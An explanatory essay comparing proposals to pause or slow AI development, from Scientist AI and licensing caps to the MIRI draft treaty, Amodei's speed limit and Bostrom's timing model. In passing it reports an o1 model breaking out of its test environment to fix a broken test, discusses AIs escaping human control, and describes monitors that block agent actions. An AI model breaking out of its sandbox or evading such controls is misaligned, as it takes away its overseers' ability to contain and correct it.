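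For a given set of theories and weights, only one number is correct. Bengio and colleagues think this makes the design safe, because a system that has to report that number can't pick an answer for its effect on the reader. A forecast could still influence events, such as an election, so they suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist.

They argue that taking away a chatbot's tools would not be enough to make it a Scientist AI. Language models learn by imitating what people write, and people have goals and sometimes lie to achieve them. A model that imitates people well may do the same. Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate claims, and estimate the probability of each.

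Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use Scientist AI for research, and developers to use it as a check on AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high. They also expect the design to become safer with more computing power, because its estimates would get closer to the correct ones. If they are right, Aguirre's limits on computing would hold back one of the safer designs along with the dangerous ones. But the paper is a research plan. A real neural network would only approximate the ideal answer, and Bengio and colleagues can't yet show how much freedom the errors would leave the network.

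### Does a catastrophe need all three?

Aguirre's argument is mostly about where the risk is greatest. He doesn't show or claim that a system with only one or two of the properties can't cause a catastrophe. He says systems with two need "major efforts to manage", and in a footnote he puts an expert virology AI in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

Some of his readers have drawn a more relaxed conclusion. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, summarised the position as building AI that is autonomous, general or intelligent, "maybe even two out of three", and suggested that this avoids the same existential risks. That is plausible if the catastrophe is an AI escaping human control. To escape, an AI would have to act without permission and outwit people in several fields, such as hacking, persuasion and finance, so weakness in any of the three properties would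 be a real obstacle.

This argument is much less plausible for deliberate misuse, because a person can supply whatever the system lacks. A terrorist, for example, can supply the autonomy that a passive but expert AI adviser lacks. Bengio and colleagues say that all three of their properties are necessary for dangerous agency, but that someone could still use Scientist AI, which has no goals, to design a biological weapon or tailor propaganda. They want security measures and laws to deal with such misuse, because the system's design can't.

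Generality can also come from how components are combined. Aguirre recommends joining limited components into larger systems that are general and highly capable, with people overseeing how the components fit together. Without that oversight, the combined system would be close to what he wants to prevent, even though no single component would be, so a rule would have to apply to the whole system.

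Recursive self-improvement is another hard case. An AI that only did AI research might be fairly narrow, but it could design a more general successor. Ralston names self-improvement separately from superintelligence, and Aguirre would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, whatever their other properties. Both are wise to do so, because a rule against the three-way combination might apply only after such a system had designed its successor.

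There is still a good argument for treating the combination more strictly than anything else, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else alone. Aguirre's licensing tiers suggest that he agrees.

### Can a capable general model remain a tool?

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping powerful AI as a tool, using Google Maps as his example. Tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool only displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate working out an action from carrying it out, so they could build even an AGI as a tool.

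The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement wouldn't last. People generally want things done, and advice is only a substitute. Human checks also slow the AI down. If a person's checks take half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The faster the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. In chess matches where people teamed up with computers, the people at first contributed a good deal, but by around 2007 their mistakes increasingly lost games.

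Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose its own experiments learns more from each one than a system that has to accept whatever data it gets. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by studying human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer the question, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, as long as it learns when not to act.

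This second argument defines action very broadly. It counts a network as acting when it chooses which part of an image to examine, which is far from running a company without supervision. AlphaGo's practice games made it better at Go but gave it no power over anything else. A developer could train a model by trial and error and then sell it only as an adviser, but the training might still affect how the model behaves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven. It gives the example of o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

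The economic argument is harder to answer, and later events have largely supported it, since the leading companies now sell their general models as agents. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow tools would win in the market, but so far they haven't displaced general agents. Commercial pressure doesn't make agents inevitable, though, and Gwern accepts that regulation might slow or stop their adoption. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to Ralston's appeal, which asks individual researchers to walk away, than to Aguirre's proposal, which would raise the legal cost of agents.

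A law would still have to deal with how easily a tool can be turned into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen even with Scientist AI. A user asks it what to do next to achieve a goal, does it, reports what happened and asks again. A short program could run the same loop, and the model might even suggest writing one. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a tool for the best plan, the most useful resource available may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

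Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting its ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also refuse to connect it to tools, and watch for users who run it in a loop. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove such restrictions. At least with current models, it is probably possible to keep a capable general model from acting as an agent for a while, but this depends on who holds the weights and how closely they monitor its use.

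This affects the three-property argument because Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people can *easily make* autonomous. Under that definition, hardly any highly capable general model would count as passive. That leaves narrow AI of any strength and general AI of roughly human ability, a much smaller set than "two out of three" suggests.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* draws the opposite lesson. It argues that if people are going to build agents anyway, better tools will only make those agents more dangerous when they arrive, so it might be best to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools. But this assumes that restrictions on agents will fail, which is the point in dispute.

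### What a pause would have to allow

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, is sympathetic to restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argued that governments could steer development as well as stop it, for instance towards systems that are narrower or less agentic, or that have short-term goals. But he guessed that giving up the more dangerous systems would mean losing more than Aguirre hopes.

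Even a delay that works perfectly would leave some people without AGI's benefits, although Aguirre says that almost everyone will still enjoy them if humanity waits until AGI is safe. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year, and Carlsmith adds a risk of perhaps 0.1% a year that something other than AI destroys civilisation. Assuming that safe superintelligence would remove both risks, he calculates that another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Useful narrow tools would strengthen the case for waiting, because any lives they saved in the meantime would reduce the harm from delay.

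Rival countries might not pause, but Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume they won't. In one of his examples, which uses invented numbers, a country that rushes to superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of human extinction, and the risk is 60% if its rival gets there first. If both go slowly, it is 10%. Each country then has a reason to rush only if the other does, though a government that doesn't believe in the risk would rush anyway. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Sharpe's essay, supports international agreements but opposes an early pause by the United States alone. He thinks it would shrink the American lead and leave less time for safety work when that work mattered most.

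Some AI development would probably continue in secret even under a joint pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress because fewer people would be working on it, but AI that does research could also speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a pause of a few years is realistic but that one lasting decades may not be.

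Because there is so little time, Carlsmith wants researchers to spend it studying how to make capable AI safe, with AI doing much of the work. This would be difficult if only narrow AI were allowed, because researchers would need capable general models both to study and to help them. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid the problem by using the time to make humans more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. He regards tool AI as a temporary stage and thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Aguirre is content to leave open whether to build it, as long as humanity decides deliberately and doesn't leave the decision to a race between companies.

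## What the pause proposals cover

None of the main pause proposals would stop all work on AI. Most would stop developers from training certain new models, but some cover releasing models or using them for AI research, and data centre moratoria cover construction. Whether a proposal would affect a particular system, such as a hospital's tumour detector, depends on what it would stop, what triggers it, what it exempts and what would end it.

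### Proposals that use GPT-4 as the limit

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it didn't define "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute explained that most researchers thought the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It didn't suggest a number. It also described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", but a smaller model can be more powerful if its developer uses better methods.

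The institute admitted that the other measures it wanted, such as oversight of large pools of computing power, would take longer than six months. It hoped that companies would use the time to coordinate and that a pause would build political will. But the letter did not make the end of the pause depend on progress, so a six-month pause that began in March 2023 would have ended by October even without any agreement.

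The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a pause with no end date. Developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety, and the systems would have to stay under democratic control. If nobody ever works out how to meet these conditions, the pause would be permanent. The proposal dates from October 2024, and the same version was still online in May 2026.

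PauseAI's ban would cover any general system that has more than 10¹² parameters (the neural network's weights), uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers can check the first two criteria before training starts. The third is harder to apply because it requires a prediction, but it is the only one that would catch a small, efficient model.

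PauseAI says that its proposed training ban does not target narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. However, it applies this exemption only to the training ban. The group also wants an international agency to approve model releases and new training runs above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters. It doesn't limit either power to general AI, so a narrow model with two billion parameters might need permission. A separate proposal to ban training on copyrighted material would affect image generators as well as chatbots. In the longer term, the group suggests considering limits on faster chips and on publishing better training algorithms, which would slow narrow AI too. It probably doesn't intend to restrict cancer software, and legislators could fix most of the problem by writing the exemption into each rule.

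### Aguirre's caps on computation

In addition to his licensing scheme, Aguirre proposes an outright ban above 10²⁷ FLOP of total computation or a running speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed limit is meant to stop an AI from thinking far faster than people can follow. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, so the speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them.

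Both limits apply to any model, including narrow ones, but narrow AI is usually far below them. If Aguirre's estimates are right, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-millionth of the cap.

His method of counting could still put some small, narrow tools above the cap. He counts every computation that contributed to a model's output, including the preparation of its training data. If a developer trains a small model on material that a larger model generated, the small model's total includes the computation used to train the larger one. A mammogram reader trained on labels from a frontier model above the cap would therefore exceed the cap too. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the data, so the developer might avoid this by having radiologists correct the labels.

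Aguirre suggests that the American government begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It could lift this pause if other countries refused to do the same. Within about a year, companies would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and countries that make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty. An international agency could then lower the cap if better algorithms made it too high, or raise it once developers could, for example, prove that their systems were safe.

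### From banning superintelligence to banning training

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence but sets no technical limit. The prohibition would last until two conditions were both met: scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

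Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. "Most" is a slightly lower standard than the usual "essentially all", but no developer could use either to decide whether to start a training run. The institute's announcement presents the prohibition as compatible with rapid work on AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Stuart Russell, a signatory, said the prohibition was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

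To enforce the statement, a government would need a limit it could check. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty with such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4 and a thousandth of his cap. In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues describe the treaty as what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice.

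They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The computation needed for a given level of ability has also fallen by about a factor of three each year, and they expect it to keep falling. These are reasonable arguments for a margin of safety. But people who signed the statement supporting a ban on superintelligence don't necessarily support the stricter policy, which would ban training another GPT-4.

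The draft has three levels:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do this much computation.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance and hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.
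- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal. The same sixteen chips would need about two years to reach this limit.

Companies could keep running the models they already had. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and many had published weights, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. A company could adapt an old language model into a medical tool, but it would need the inspectors' approval if the adaptation took more than 10²² FLOP.

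Article IV allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests. An exemption could let a developer exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give it a presumption of approval below that limit. The treaty's technical body "may authorize" exemptions for activities that its director considers safe, and the United States or China could veto any of them. This protects narrow AI less firmly than PauseAI's exemption, but it has the advantage that someone would check whether a supposedly narrow system really was narrow.

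Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad". It includes any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, and they say a better definition would clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. The breadth hardly matters for the training rules, because training a spellchecker takes less than 10²² FLOP. It matters more for the treaty's restrictions on research, which don't depend on the size of a training run. Their stated aim is to stop research that leads to more capable general models and leave beneficial narrow AI alone, but a more efficient way to train neural networks may help both.

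The rule most likely to inconvenience a developer of narrow AI would require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. A hospital research group with three standard eight-chip servers would exceed the limit even if it used them only to study scans. It might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

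The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project.

### Proposals to slow AI that does AI research

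The main proposals of 2026 focus more on AI that helps build its own successors than on the size of training runs. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

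ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. The statement they signed said that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked for the means to do so, which a government could build and never use. Some signatories may well want a slowdown now, but the statement did not ask for one.

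In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

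The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh's newsletter post on the essay, *AI* (2026), cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is starting with 14 days for its own models. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the 14-day period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

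This wait would barely affect narrow AI such as a hospital's tumour detector, which isn't used to design better language models. It would also have little effect on general-purpose AI used for other purposes, so it is much less restrictive than a pause. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

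### Bills in Congress and California

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have put forward. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would impose a general pause or override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would use independent organisations to check models.

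The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. A licence that applied only at release would not stop a company from using a powerful model for its own AI research. The draft would also let a federal centre for AI standards require human oversight and limit either how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources that go into developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

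In December, the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which resembles Amodei's speed limit and would take effect in April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. The bill would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research. It would also have to wait a set period after last changing a new model's weights before using the model to automate that research, though it could sell the model to customers during that time.

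The bill therefore restricts a company's use of its own model more tightly than its customers' use of it. A startup that builds a narrow product on the model would lose nothing during the wait. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 27 could operate alongside any of them.

### A lawsuit and moratoria on data centres

In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. An order would directly bind only those five companies, not a hospital that develops its own software or a foreign developer such as DeepSeek. The court would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, and whether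 an order would still apply to them after competitors had moved ahead.

Moratoria on data centres don't distinguish between narrow and general AI. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres for AI. The same data centre can train a frontier model one month and analyse hospital scans the next, so limiting construction would make computing scarcer for both. Companies could also still train larger models in existing data centres. A moratorium is therefore an imprecise way to prevent AGI, although some supporters are more worried about electricity bills, and for them it doesn't matter what the computing is used for.

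Scher and colleagues propose almost the opposite. Large data centres could stay open under private ownership, and monitors would check that the chips ran only permitted work.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would stop | Trigger | What it would leave alone | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Training | More powerful than GPT-4 | Other AI research, and systems on the market | Six months or more |
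| PauseAI | Training of general AI | Over 10¹² parameters, over 10²⁵ FLOP, or expected abilities beyond GPT-4's | Narrow AI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
| Aguirre's caps | Training and running | Over 10²⁷ FLOP, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Systems below the caps, subject to his licensing rules | International agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Better than all humans at most cognitive tasks | All other AI | Scientific consensus and public support |
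| MIRI draft treaty | Training, and some research | Over 10²⁴ FLOP, or over 10²³ for existing models | Training below 10²² FLOP, and whatever the technical body exempts | Proven alignment methods, and controls on misuse |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing by itself | None | All AI | Not applicable |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a new model to improve the next | A new frontier model | Other uses | 60 to 90 days for each model |
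| SAFE AI Act | Unsafe release or internal use, and growth above set limits | Government tests and standards | AI that isn't at the frontier | No fixed end |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | An advanced model | AI that isn't advanced | Approval of the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models | A government decision | AI that isn't at the frontier | No fixed end |
| California's SB 27 | Some AI research, and early use of new models for it | $1 billion in yearly spending and a model over 10²⁵ FLOP | Smaller developers, and sales to customers | A set period for each model; no fixed end to the computing limit |
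| November lawsuit | Development by five companies | The "most advanced" models | Other developers | The court's decision |
| Data-centre moratoria | Construction | A new data centre | Work in existing data centres | Depends on the proposal |

Only PauseAI's proposal and the MIRI draft have explicit exemptions for narrow uses, while Aguirre gives narrow systems lighter rules below his caps. The other proposals about AI models spare narrow AI mainly by targeting very large or very capable models, which works as long as narrow systems stay small.

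### Four systems as examples

The differences are easier to see with particular systems. Suppose that a developer wants to train each of the following while a proposal is in force:

- A mammogram reader that takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much as AlphaFold.
- A self-driving model that takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a figure chosen for illustration.
- DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
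- A new frontier model that takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that trend, starting from GPT-4 in early 2023, would lead to between 3 × 10²⁷ and 7 × 10²⁷ by late 2026.

| Proposal | Mammogram reader | Self-driving model | DeepSeek-V3 | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Stopped for at least six months |
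| PauseAI | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Aguirre | Allowed, perhaps with a safety check before release | Allowed after registration, with a safety check before release | Allowed, perhaps with a safety check before release | Stopped |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless it would be superintelligent |
| MIRI draft treaty | Allowed | Needs approval, which a carve-out could make easier | Stopped | Stopped |
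| Amodei's speed limit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with a wait before it helps to build the next |
| Three federal bills | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably outside | Allowed unless the government blocks it |
| Data-centre moratoria | Allowed in existing data centres | Allowed in existing data centres | Allowed in existing data centres | Allowed in existing data centres |

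Every proposal would allow the mammogram reader, though Aguirre's might require a safety check before release. He counts a system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as a good mammogram reader would. A self-driving model that drives as well as an expert is also strong in autonomy, so it would fall under his stricter rules for systems with two of the three properties.

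The driving model is the clearest test of the MIRI carve-outs. At 5 × 10²³ FLOP, it would need written approval from both countries' inspectors unless the technical body had created a presumption in its favour. A next version that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal without a carve-out. Either government could veto the carve-out, so a car company in one country might depend on the other country's government for approval.

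The proposals differ most on whether they cover DeepSeek-V3. It took about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute, but Scher and colleagues place it near the state of the art of August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute described a pause both as covering models more powerful than GPT-4, which would have included DeepSeek-V3, and as covering models larger than GPT-4, which would not have. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is below PauseAI's limits on both parameters and computation, so only the capability test would cover it. Its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute would make it illegal to train under the MIRI draft, but people could keep using existing copies.

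The proposals differ widely even on the new frontier model, the kind of system that most worries their supporters. PauseAI, Aguirre and MIRI would all forbid it, while Amodei would let a company train and sell it. The Statement on Superintelligence would affect it only if someone could show in advance that it would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which nobody can reliably do.

### Limits that models have already passed

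Developers have already passed the limits in the proposals of 2023 and 2024. Every leading model of late 2026 is far more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP was out of date when the group published it, since training GPT-4 had taken about twice that much. Aguirre set his cap above every model that existed in March 2025, but if the growth that Epoch AI estimated has continued, the largest models have probably passed that too. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so this is hard to confirm.

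An old limit can still be useful, but its effect changes as models improve. In 2023, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have kept the frontier roughly where it was. If governments adopted PauseAI's limits now, companies could not train a new general model even if it were much weaker than Claude Fable 5.2, which people already use. Fable might stay on sale, but only if it passed PauseAI's separate checks for dangerous capabilities. A proposal to freeze AI at its present level would therefore need a higher limit. Anyone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous would need rules on using them as well as training them.

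Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the models of their time. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Their draft is more lenient in this respect, because it would not require anyone to delete a model.

Better algorithms also let developers build more capable models within a fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 two years later with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the level the MIRI draft bans, so the developer would need only the inspectors' approval. For this reason, the draft lets the technical body's director lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

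## The case that the main benefits need general AI

Stopping the training of more capable general models would also delay any benefits from those models. Many opponents of a pause expect these benefits to be enormous, and think narrow AI could provide only a small part of them. If they are right, a pause could lead to millions of deaths, even if it didn't restrict narrow systems such as those that read mammograms.

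### The claim that slowing AI costs lives

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (reprinted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*). He called it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was blocked, and he listed car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI could address. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* replied that he was "fighting a strawman", since most reasonable people like technology.

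At least two of his three examples don't obviously need general AI. Software that prevents crashes has to drive, and software that prevents friendly fire has to tell one side's soldiers from the other's, but neither has to do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. His claim therefore works best as an argument against slowing all AI, which few people propose.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes an argument that applies specifically to general AI. In simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labour makes economies grow ten or more times as fast. The paper argues that such AI would then drive nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards, so stopping it would be like "halting technology itself", and it compares proposing a pause today to proposing to pause electricity in 1880. A collection of narrow tools probably couldn't have the same effect, because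 each replaces workers in only one kind of task. However, the argument depends on the growth models being right, and unlike with AI today, nobody in 1880 had serious reasons to think that electricity might kill everyone.

### Bostrom's model

The most careful case for speed comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for many years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. Every day 170,000 people die, or about 62 million a year, and without superintelligence everyone now alive will eventually die too.

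Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching superintelligence now, as opposed to never, then increases life expectancy if

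(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The two sides are equal when x is about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Those are startling numbers, but they answer the question of whether to launch now or never, and hardly anyone faces that choice. People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of catastrophe start at p₀ and shrink at a rate r. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

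t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if the formula gives a negative number. Roughly speaking, it's worth waiting for as long as another year of safety research would save more people at the launch than would die of other causes during that year.

If the risk starts at 20% and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months. The table shows some other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

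| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

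High starting risks generally call for longer waits, though most of the delays are well under ten years. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. Bostrom concludes that long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and progress is neither fast nor negligible.

However, this conclusion depends heavily on the death rate. If one person in 40 died each year, about 205 million of today's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths early on. Most people are young enough to live through a ten-year wait for the launch. With the current rate of about 0.76% a year, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years in the 20% example, instead of eight months. The right answer is probably a little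 lower, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but still many times Bostrom's figure.

The delays also depend on how people value the future. With a 50% starting risk and 1% annual progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. Adding a typical dislike of gambling with years of life raises it to 4.4 years. Better research on AI safety would not settle which of these assumptions is right.

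### The short pauses that Bostrom supports

Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they put it into general use. Until such a system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it does, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research.

In his model, Bostrom assumes that once AGI exists, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% a year, and eventually to 2%. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and researchers make 5% progress a year in the meantime. The best pause before launch is then about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If people could also choose how fast to approach AGI, in both cases they should get there as quickly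 as possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The argument depends mostly on the rates, which are assumptions. If the late burst of safety progress turned out to be small, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it. The plan also needs someone to stop just when launching would be most profitable. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says the leader is currently only a few months ahead, which is less than the 1.3-year pause that is often best in his model.

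He is also open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. He is more wary of a government moratorium or an international ban, and lists many ways they could backfire. Work could move to less careful countries, for example, or an exemption for national security could push AI research into the military. He says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

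The comparison with surgery is also weak because a heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. In a comment on *The costs of caution*, a reader compares such a launch to a flight to utopia that has a 10% chance of crashing and that everyone has to board. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. Those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would generally shorten the best delay.

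### Whether a pause could become permanent

A pause might also delay AI for far longer than intended. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (November 2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now would probably mean it is never developed. wolajacy thinks only two basic forces push AI forward, Moore's law (the long-running trend for chips to provide more computing power for the same money) and growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. On this view, investors scare easily, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a period when funding dries up, and progress would then have to rely on Moore's law alone.

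This is a good reason to expect the effects of a pause to outlast the pause itself. Companies could continue to earn money from existing models, but much of today's investment is a bet on better ones. An AI winter alone wouldn't make the loss permanent, though. If chips kept getting cheaper, someone could eventually afford to train a powerful model without an investment boom, so a permanent pause would depend on politics as well as economics.

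Bostrom suggests how politics could keep delaying superintelligence. Governments might put off its launch like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The people in charge might also always be healthy and not very old, so they would always prefer to wait a few more decades, even as the people who had waited longest died.

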